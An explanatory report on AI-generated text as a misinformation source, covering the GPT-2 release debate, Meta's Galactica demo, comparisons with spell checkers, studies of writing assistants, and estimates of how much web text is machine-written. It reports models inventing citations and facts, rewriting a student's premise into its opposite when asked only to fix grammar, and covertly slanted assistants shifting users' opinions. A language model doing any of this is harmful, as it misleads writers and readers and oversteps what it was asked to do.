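# Machine-generated text as a source of misinformation, and the case for making detection tools common

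## The argument that machine text would fill the web

Machine-generated text is text whose wording comes mainly from a language model, a computer program trained to predict the next piece of text. In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn an invented headline into a complete news story with invented quotations and statistics. Since then people have argued that much online prose will soon be partly machine-written and factually unreliable, and that the best response is to make everyone familiar with the technology and the tools for detecting it. The argument grew out of a dispute over whether OpenAI should release GPT-2 to the public.

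During training, a language model works through a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next word. To write, it takes some opening words, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might follow, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats the process with the longer text. Vincent (2019), in *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, illustrates the task with the sentence "My trip to the beach was cut short by bad ...". "Dogs" or "fruit" would be grammatical, but anyone who knows about beaches will guess "weather". A program that reliably guesses "weather" has learned some knowledge of the world along with the grammar.

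In AI-assisted text, either a person writes a draft that a language model corrects, rephrases or extends, or the model writes a draft that the person revises. Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whatever the intent of the person spreading it, such as an invented statistic that a student copies into an essay without checking. It is also disinformation when someone spreads it in order to deceive, as when a lobbying firm orders ten thousand fake comments that repeat the same statistic.

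A detector is a tool that estimates, from the text alone, whether a language model wrote or edited it. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-generated texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. If a detector flags 90 of 100 machine-generated essays and 2 of 100 human ones, its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Developers often quote "accuracy" instead, which is the share of all texts the tool sorts correctly and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

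### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2 on February 14 and explained why the company would not release it in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages, which OpenAI found through links that users of the forum site Reddit had approved of. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but did poorly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, it was cheap to run and easy to steer, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company therefore published only a much smaller version. It added that the public would have to "become more skeptical of text they find online", as it already had to be with images.

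The most sweeping forecasts came from people who talked to reporters that week. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, told Vincent that the technology now existed to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that "would drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, expected someone to poison online discussion with "coherent nonsense". In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Clark predicted that the technology would become useful for propaganda in one or two years. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, was unimpressed and told the same magazine that people can easily write fake news without any AI.

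OpenAI at first refused to release the full model, but soon began releasing it in stages. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasons. Researchers could study each size before the next one appeared, and the public would have time to adapt to a world in which it is wise "to mistrust everything they read a little more".

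Studies by OpenAI's partners during those nine months had mixed results. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people GPT-2 news stories that a person had selected from a larger batch. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In later testing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI treated that small difference as a reason to publish the full model in November. This reasoning applies only to the risk the full model added, since OpenAI had already published the smaller one. Kreps and McCain also noticed readers explaining away errors because the story seemed plausible overall, which Solaiman and colleagues took as a reason to invest in public education.

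OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had watched public forums and websites, where they found some talk of spam and phishing but nobody writing the code for it. OpenAI was most worried about governments and skilled criminal groups, but its staff acknowledged that they could not watch these groups in the same way, so the finding is good evidence only about amateurs.

### Zhang's case for release

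Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argues against secrecy in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He first divides dangerous technologies into two classes. Destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, do physical damage, while deceptive ones, such as photo editing, deepfakes and the printing press, influence people's minds.

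Zhang accepts heavy restriction of both materials and knowledge for sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies, because knowing about a technology like nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from its effects, such as fallout. He adds that declining to publish is a weak restriction, since other researchers will reproduce most discoveries within months or years. He argues that deceptive technologies, by contrast, lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do, so the right policy is to publicise them as widely as possible.

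Zhang's example is Photoshop. Stalin's regime removed executed rivals from official photographs when few people knew that photographs could be altered. Decades later Photoshop let any teenager do the same, and people worried about the consequences. Thirty years on, Zhang writes, society is relatively unscathed, "precisely because everyone knows about Photoshop". He expects public awareness to limit the harm from generated text in the same way.

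Zhang makes two supporting arguments about GPT-2 itself. He says that publishing it openly would spread awareness far beyond the specialists who read research blogs, and that its samples were too incoherent to misuse directly anyway. OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. The second argument would hold only until the next good model. It was also weaker than Zhang first thought. In a correction to the essay, he admits that he had linked to the wrong page of samples and that the unselected ones were much closer in quality to the selected ones. He accepted a short delay before the release of an especially dangerous deceptive tool if its makers committed to a date.

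The argument then depends entirely on the claim about awareness, and the only evidence for that claim is one historical comparison without measurements. Stalin had more important means of staying in power than retouched photographs. Society's survival after Photoshop does not show that awareness was the cause, or that the public now doubts the right photographs.

### Replies and refusals

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He agreed that awareness of a technology is crucial for countering it, but thought the Photoshop comparison failed because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media to find out what is true.

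His main worry was astroturfing, the manufacture of false grassroots support. He argues that astroturfers previously had to choose between cheap comments and convincing ones. Fake comments to the US Federal Communications Commission in favour of ending net neutrality were easy to recognise because they followed nearly identical templates, while paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive. A language model can write endlessly varied comments at almost no cost. Even a reader who knows that such models exist cannot tell which of five hundred differently worded comments a model wrote.

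Zelikman also thinks that text plays a different role in people's lives than photographs do. People mostly tell one another things in words, and pictures usually back up what the words say. Someone who stops trusting photographs can still turn to written accounts, but much less is left for someone who stops trusting those.

He compares the advice to adapt with telling people in a flood to learn to live underwater, and he describes three ways of adapting. Websites could verify that every user is a person, but users would lose their anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but this would put them in echo chambers and make open forums unworkable. Or everyone could write longer texts than a machine can, but few would bother, and better models would match them. Yet he expected somebody to reproduce GPT-2 within months whatever OpenAI did, and he knew that governments and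 large companies could afford to do so. Withholding the model would therefore do little more than give lawmakers some time.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published by fast.ai the day after the announcement, estimated that secrecy would hold for a couple of months. A month's training would need 80 graphics processors at a rental cost of about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Howard welcomed the delay as time to prepare, by analogy with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw helps others prepare before publishing the details. But he argued that $100,000 would not stop a foreign power bent on swinging an election, though it would stop small organisations that wanted to study the model. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it, and he thought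 that defence would be stronger if many people used it. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, published the day before, that such prose would be impossible to filter. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Others replicated the model about as quickly as the sceptics had predicted. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size on computing power that Google gave him. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own, and promised to publish the model on July 1, 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. On June 13 he announced that he would not release it. According to Solaiman and colleagues, discussions with other researchers had changed his mind.

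His model also turned out to be poor. His *Addendum* compares it with GPT-2 by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower scores are better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from long passages, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's copy 109.47. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest model OpenAI had already published. He still held it back because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because releasing it would undercut his message.

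Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling, worked with colleagues to reproduce many of GPT-2's results for about $50,000 worth of computing, as described in *OpenGPT-2*. They chose to release the model publicly and presented this as a step against abuse. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) had reported that the best detector for its own generator, Grover, was Grover itself. Cohen concluded in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding a model slows research on countermeasures more than it slows replication.

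That is partly right. To train a detector, researchers need a large supply of a generator's output, and OpenAI had published such a supply in May without the full model. OpenAI's own best detector was built on a different kind of model from GPT-2. Researchers do need the generator, though, to test how detectors cope when an adversary retrains it on new material. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release helps defence, but pointed out that it also enables the misuse, and that the defences don't stop all of it.

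The debate over the staged release of GPT-2 was never clearly settled. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some people disputed the staged release while others still recommend the method. In any case, cost is no longer an obstacle. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a model of that class at around $20.

### Galactica

The 2019 debate was mostly about people who intended to deceive, but in November 2022 it turned to people who mean no harm. That month Meta, the parent company of Facebook, released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta advertised it as able to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. The demonstration lasted three days. Users found that Galactica produced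 hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) written in the confident style of a journal article.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried Galactica and got references to papers that do not exist. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports his warning that such text would slip into real scientific submissions, where it would be "realistic but wrong or biased" and hard to detect. Other papers would then repeat its false citations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counted 85% of the statements in Galactica's article about him as incorrect, and called the release a possible tipping point in the flow of misinformation. In his newsletter post *A Few Words About Bullshit*, he described the output as "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math". Nautilus discusses a sentence in which Galactica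 stated the purpose of a study on the benefits of crushed glass. The study presumably did not exist, and the program had no way to check.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica. According to The Decoder, he told critics that it was a convenience for writers, like a driving assistant in a car, and not a substitute for thinking. He also said that some papers written with its help would contain new and interesting science. He repeated the comparison the next year. AI Business' *WAICF '23* (2023) reported that he told an audience writers must keep their hands on the keyboard, as drivers keep theirs on the wheel, because these programs generate "pretty convincing nonsense". Other defenders of text generators compare them to spell checkers.

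Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess wrote in The Conversation that when they asked Galactica about their own research fields, it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details. They argued that if only an expert can spot the errors, the program is useless for explaining anything to non-experts and is at best a fancy autocomplete for experts.

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng, a prominent teacher of machine learning, praised the research and asked for less vitriol towards the researchers, but said that Meta should have assessed benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demonstration to everyone. He explained that training rewards a model for making the text in its training set likely, and that a model can do well by that standard while making up facts. He also repeated LeCun's strongest point, that people had worried for years about the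 misuse of language models and it largely had not happened. The Decoder likewise saw no sign yet of an AI-driven flood of fake news.

Both observations date from the last weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, so LeCun had been appealing to the experience of a much smaller group of users. Marcus renewed his warning by comparing costs. He wrote in Communications of the ACM that Russian troll farms spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, whereas a custom-trained language model could now be bought outright for less than $500,000. His comparison does not include the cost of getting people to read the propaganda.

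### Five claims

None of these people made the whole argument. It consists of five claims, and some could be true while others are false. Machine text could be abundant and false but do little harm if few people read or believed it. It could also do great harm without either of the proposed remedies working.

1. Much online text will be machine-written. Howard told Vincent that the means to fill the web already existed, and Zelikman expected a flood of realistic fake posts on Reddit if anyone published a complete model. Neither said what share of the web they had in mind.
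2. That text will be factually unreliable. Black and Marcus said this of Galactica, and Ng gave a reason to expect it of any model trained only to produce likely text.
3. The result will be harm. Clark feared for people's ability to hold real conversations, Black for the scientific record. Socher doubted that AI added much to what human liars could already do.
4. Familiarity protects readers. This is Zhang's claim in its strong form. OpenAI's call for more scepticism is a milder version, and Zelikman accepted that awareness is necessary while denying that it is enough.
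5. Detectors help when they are in common use. Howard wanted defensive tools in many hands, and Cohen wanted generators released so that researchers could build them. Solaiman and colleagues came closest to joining this claim to the fourth: they expected detection to improve through a combination of public education, better documentation, easily available tools and metadata, meaning information about a text such as which account posted it and how fast. OpenAI had meanwhile estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, when the best methods it knew of managed somewhere in the low to mid 90s.

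## How far a text generator is like a spell checker

A language model is like a spell checker in some uses and not in others, depending mainly on how much of the text it supplies. People who defend text generators often compare them to widely accepted writing tools such as spell checkers. A spell checker doesn't make a text less true, so if a language model is only a stronger tool of the same kind, there is little reason to expect its users to publish more falsehoods than before.

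### What a spell checker does

A basic spell checker splits a text into words and looks each one up in a stored list. If a word is not on the list, the program underlines it and searches for near matches, usually by counting how many letters it would have to add, delete, replace or swap to turn one word into the other. "Recieve" is one swap away from "receive", so "receive" appears near the top of the suggestions. The writer picks a suggestion or ignores the underlining.

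A spell checker compares letters, not meanings, so it misses any mistake that happens to be a real word, such as "there" for "their". It also underlines correct names and technical terms that are not on its list. Macmillan's *Make spell checkers work for you*, a section of a writing handbook, warns that it may offer "bizarre substitutes" for them. Igo, in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, says a spell checker only works if the writer's attempt is close to the right word. These faults do little damage because writers can look up any doubtful word in a dictionary, as Macmillan advises, and settle the question in seconds.

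### From correcting words to supplying claims

Grammar checkers analyze whole sentences, so their suggestions can change what a sentence claims. In the early 2000s, Microsoft Word underlined "regression" in "Multiple regression was run" and suggested "regressions". If the writer accepted, Word then suggested changing "was" to "were". Multiple regression is a statistical method, so the edited sentence reported several analyses instead of one.

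Predictive text offers words that the writer has not typed yet. Google added such a feature, Smart Compose, to Gmail in 2018. In *The Next Word*, Seabrook (2019), a bad speller who had long relied on spell checkers, describes trying it. He writes that spell checkers corrected words he already had in mind, whereas Smart Compose was "coming up with them for me". He began an email to his son with "I am p", meaning to write "pleased", and the program suggested "proud of you". He accepted the suggestion, although he had not set out to say that. Because it was about his own feelings, he could tell whether it was true. Paul Lambert, who ran the product, told Seabrook that predictions become less accurate the further they run from what the user has typed. Smart Compose generally stopped after a phrase or two.

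Today's language models also rephrase whole passages and write full drafts from a few notes.

| Task | Who supplies the wording | Who supplies the claims | How the user can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | The writer, apart from single words | The writer | Glance at the word or open a dictionary |
| Correcting grammar | The writer, apart from small changes | The writer, though a small change can alter a claim | Reread the sentence |
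| Predicting the next words | Both | Both | Ask "is that what I meant?" |
| Rephrasing | Mostly the software | The writer, if the software preserves the meaning | Compare the two versions line by line |
| Drafting from notes or a request | The software | Mostly the software | Research each claim |

Laws that exempt standard editing from labelling rules have to define where in this table standard editing ends. Detectors often have to score texts that a person wrote and a model polished.

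Suppose someone types "Marie Curie recieved the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911", which is true but misspelled.

- **Correction:** "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." This adds no claims.
- **Rephrasing:** "In 1911, Marie Curie became the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry." This adds the claim that no woman had won that prize before, which is true.
- **Expansion:** "In 1911, Marie Curie became the first person to win a second Nobel Prize when she received the chemistry award for her work on radium and polonium. She shared it with her husband Pierre and used the money to found the Radium Institute in Paris." This adds five claims. It was her second Nobel Prize, nobody had won two before, and the award was for radium and polonium; all of that is true. The other two claims are false. Pierre had died in 1906, and the University of Paris and the Pasteur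 Institute founded the Radium Institute in 1909.

The claim about Pierre is believable because the couple did share the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. A writer who knew only the original fact could reread the expanded version many times without finding the mistakes.

Language models sometimes change a writer's claims even when asked only for corrections. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars under five different instructions. The essays were written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for such cars. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's premise, so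 the conclusion no longer follows from it.

The models also received an expert's comments on each essay's claims, evidence and wording. Some of the new content may have come from those comments, but a reversed premise probably did not. The models replaced much more vocabulary than the students did when revising their own work. On a measure of how far word frequencies differ between two drafts, where 0 means no difference, most students scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted meaning the least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when it made general revisions.

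Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how the effect grows with the amount of help. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's full paragraph, from bullet points, or only from a number between 0 and 100 for how strongly the writer agreed with the proposal. About 10,000 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on qualities such as clarity and confidence.

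Readers scored twenty qualities of the writer and the text from 0 to 100. Scores for the AI versions differed from scores for the writers' own by an average of 4.8 points when the model had rewritten a full paragraph, 6.0 when it had "improved" one, 10.2 when it had started from bullet points, and 10.5 when it had only the number. Rewriting therefore had nearly half the effect of writing from scratch. The scores reflect readers' impressions and don't measure whether the facts are right.

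### What the comparison gets right

LeCun, who defended Galactica by likening it to driving assistance, also compared it with predictive text. In the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022), a blog post by the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman, he wrote that Galactica "should be viewed as a super predictive keyboard" that guesses what a scientist will type next, including references, tables and formulas. Critics had circulated an article it had generated on the benefits of eating crushed glass. LeCun answered that this was like calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

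Gelman had formed a different impression when LeCun announced that "Galactica will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". LeCun had also posted that it would not write papers automatically. Gelman replied that the critics probably feared people would run it "in autopilot mode" and that others would believe the results. Both men could be right, because the same program can finish a phrase or produce ten pages from a title. The Decoder reports that Black thought Galactica was no use even as a writing aid.

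Text generators are like spell checkers in that people quickly come to treat them as ordinary. According to Seabrook, Smart Compose was saving its users two billion keystrokes a week little more than a year after Google introduced it. Macmillan credits spell checkers with weeding out many once-common misspellings over twenty years, a change few people would want to reverse.

The tools also help people who find writing hard. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points on perceived confidence, while writers who already sounded very confident gained only 2.6. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, so this is indirect evidence about people writing in a second language. Still, it suggests that a language model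 can hide much of what readers would otherwise judge them for. But if everyone uses one, employers and teachers can learn less about a person from a well-written page.

Authors are also responsible for the false statements they publish, whatever tool they write with. LeCun's comparison with driving assistance relies on the same idea, but a writer often can't tell that a generated sentence is false the way a driver can see the car leaving its lane. One of Gelman's commenters also objected to the kitchen-knife argument, saying that people who build a tool share some responsibility for how others use it.

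In later slides, LeCun (2023) described language models as good for first drafts and stylistic polishing but not for factual answers. LeCun (2024) again recommended them for writing assistance and first drafts. But the first draft of a factual article consists largely of factual claims, so it is safe only if the writer checks them.

### Whether writers check

Most writers lack the knowledge to catch some errors, such as the mixed-up details that Snoswell and Burgess spotted in Galactica's accounts of their own fields of expertise.

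Writers also miss errors they could have caught. Long before language models could write letters, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. The researchers used admission test scores to divide the students into groups with stronger and weaker verbal skills.

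The results, published in 2005, differed by type of error:

- **Errors that Word flagged:** the software helped everyone, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones.
- **Correct passages that Word flagged:** both groups did far worse with the software on, because they followed its bad advice and spoiled good text.
- **Errors that Word missed:** the stronger students left nearly twice as many in place when the software was on, and lost their advantage over the weaker students.

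The Daily Northwestern (2003) reported early totals for the 33 undergraduates. Students with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, and those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. Two of these averages exceed the number of test items (fifteen), so the totals presumably include mistakes the students added.

These totals probably exaggerate the harm in everyday use, because the researchers chose the mix of errors and Word was wrong about two-thirds of the test items. In an ordinary letter, Word may well do more good than harm. The result for missed errors is more widely relevant, because it suggests that good writers stopped looking carefully wherever Word had underlined nothing. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) use the term "automation bias" when a computer's alerts make some errors more likely or cause errors that people would not otherwise make.

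A generated paragraph usually has no underlining to mark possible errors, and its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Röttger and colleagues told their writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers made changes only 23% of the time, and most of those were tiny. Perhaps the paragraphs needed no editing, since the writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

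Readers, however, rated the AI versions as taking more extreme positions than the writers' own paragraphs, by 4.5 points out of 100. Most writers said they would not want this. The study had low stakes, so people may read more carefully before sending a job application or a complaint to their landlord.

### How suggestions change the writer's opinions

Unlike a spell checker's word list, a language model's suggestions can favour one side of an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others, split into two groups, saw suggestions from GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

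Independent judges then labelled the participants' sentences. Compared with people who wrote alone, those who saw favourable suggestions were twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those who saw critical suggestions were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey after the task, 45% of the group with favourable suggestions said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical suggestions shifted stated opinions the other way by a similar amount.

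Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who took four to six minutes over their five sentences leaned towards the model's side. Only 30% of the people who disagreed with the suggestions noticed that they were unbalanced, and only 10% of those who agreed did. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong and asked for opinions soon after the writing, so the experiment shows what a biased assistant can do in one sitting, but not how long the change in opinion lasts or how large it would be with an ordinary assistant.

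Members of the same team then tested weightier subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. Opinions again moved towards the program's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

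The new experiments also compared suggestions with ready-made arguments. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had the stronger effect, and warning participants about the bias did not prevent this effect. The researchers think this happens because people who write out a view tend to adopt it.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens during writing. They interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with a slanted assistant, replaying the session on screen, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had finished thinking of the next point. The writer then stopped searching for an idea, judged the suggested one and developed it if it seemed acceptable. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were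 more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly.

The participants felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In principle, a spell checker gives its user the same freedom. But a person who types "recieve" already knows which word they want and can recognise it in a list, while a writer who has not yet decided what to argue has nothing to compare the suggestion with.

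The evidence on assistants that nobody deliberately slanted is less consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. People who had the model write much of their essay took a neutral position 69% more often than people who wrote alone. The 55 with access chose how heavily to use the model, so perhaps people without a firm opinion used it more. Essays by people who only asked it for information or advice resembled those of people without access to it.

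Röttger and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that AI help made writers seem more extreme and confident. The models in that study always had access to the writer's position, whereas a person asking for an essay about money and happiness may not have told the model their view. That could explain the difference, though neither study tested it.

### Many writers, one model

The same few models now help very large numbers of people, so even small changes to each text can add up. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, students who revised their own essays shifted the meaning in many different directions, while three models from different companies all moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made readers' ratings more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities they measured. Science News raises the possibility that a biased model with enough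 users could sway a whole population on a policy. That is an extrapolation from single writing sessions, but it is more plausible for models that shift texts in the same direction than for a spell checker, whose mistakes are scattered.

Writing text faster does not make it faster to check. In *Workman, blame not thy tools!*, a 2024 blog post, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad places "innocent spell-checking" at one end of a range that runs to fraud and disinformation. He adds that people already write far more scientific papers than anyone reads.

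The more a model changes a text, the more that text can influence its readers. Röttger and colleagues showed political paragraphs to 7,996 new readers and measured how far each reader's opinion moved. The AI version moved readers 2.87 points further on a 100-point scale than the writer's own when the two left very different impressions, but it was no more persuasive when the impressions were much the same. Another 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, in the hope of getting more back. They gave 2.49 pence more to authors whose AI version differed a lot from their own writing, and 0.58 pence more when it differed little.

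The team also tried to make the assistants more faithful to their users. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference either. But generating several versions and using a second program to pick the one that best matched the writer's own stance cut the exaggeration by 55%. Writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%, which gives companies little commercial reason to offer the more faithful version.

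## How much online text is machine-written

By August 2026, about a quarter of the longer pages on the public web contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to the largest of five main studies. The other four studies' figures range from 9% to 50%, mainly because they measure different things. *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. All five studies' figures are well below that estimate.

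Each study estimates prevalence, the true share of texts in a collection that are machine-generated or AI-assisted. Two of them cover both old and new pages in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of billions of public web pages about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a prevalence of 23.6% in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of English pages in July 2026.

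*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites as machine-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of new English articles are AI-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found AI use in 9.1% of newspaper articles from the summer of 2025.

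| Study | Sample | Detector | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in any language from 71 snapshots, 2019 to 2026, each with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram on all pages, Binoculars on English ones | Any page that a model wrote or edited, after correction for detector errors | 23.6% of pages, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots, 2021 to 2026 | Open Pangram | A score of at least 0.2, where 0 means human and 1 means AI | 10% of pages, July 2026; 35% of those with a date after ChatGPT's release |
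| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, 2022 to 2025, one per site | Pangram v3 | Generated or AI-assisted text in the page's longest paragraph | About 35% of new sites, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with dates from 2020 to 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Articles that are mostly generated or AI-assisted | 49.9% of new articles, early 2026 |
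| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, June to September 2025 | Pangram | Articles that are wholly or partly generated | 9.1% of articles |

All five studies used detectors from one company, Pangram, so a flaw in its detectors could bias every figure in the same direction. Pangram also gave free use of its software to Visokay and colleagues and to Dolezal and colleagues, and some of Russell's co-authors work there. The upward trend does have some independent support. Graphite found a similar rise with each of its three detectors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used only Binoculars, a free detector of a different kind, and estimated that 20.9% of English-language sites in Common Crawl consisted mostly of machine text in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. Bestvater and colleagues also used a method that needs no detector, counting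 words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "testament". These words were more than twice as common in 2026 as in early 2023.

### All pages and new pages

Bestvater and colleagues found AI-generated text in 10% of all English pages but in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The overall figure is lower because it includes older pages that are still online, such as a recipe from 2015, which no language model of the time could have written.

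Pew's 35% figure is less certain. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. The figure happens to equal the one from Dolezal and colleagues, but it covers pages dated within the previous three and a half years, while theirs covers sites that were new in mid-2025.

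The trend also depends on whether a study counts new pages or all pages. Graphite found that mostly machine-written articles made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, but that their share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share across all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

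Both could be right. If half of all new pages are machine-written, the share among all pages will keep rising until it reaches half. But a constant share of new pages would not by itself nearly double the rate of that growth. Some of the acceleration probably comes from pages that Graphite did not sample, such as shop pages and company home pages, or from old pages that their owners have rewritten with AI.

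### Which pages and how much AI

Graphite kept only pages with article markup, hidden code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. Publishers who want search traffic have the most reason to add this markup and to produce articles cheaply. The 50% figure therefore applies to one commercially driven part of the web.

Dolezal and colleagues sampled one page per site, which gives a new hobby blog the same weight as a national newspaper. Small sites have more machine text than large ones, so this probably raises the figure. A minimum page length probably raises it too. Visokay and colleagues estimated a prevalence of 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for pages under 150 words, though they had to assume that their detectors detect machine text equally well at every length.

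The figures also depend on how much AI use makes a text count as machine-written. Counting only wholly generated articles would lower Russell and colleagues' figure for newspapers from 9.1% to 5.2%, because the other 3.9% mixed human and machine passages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) makes a similar point about Graphite's finding of an even split between human and AI writing, since a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit an article.

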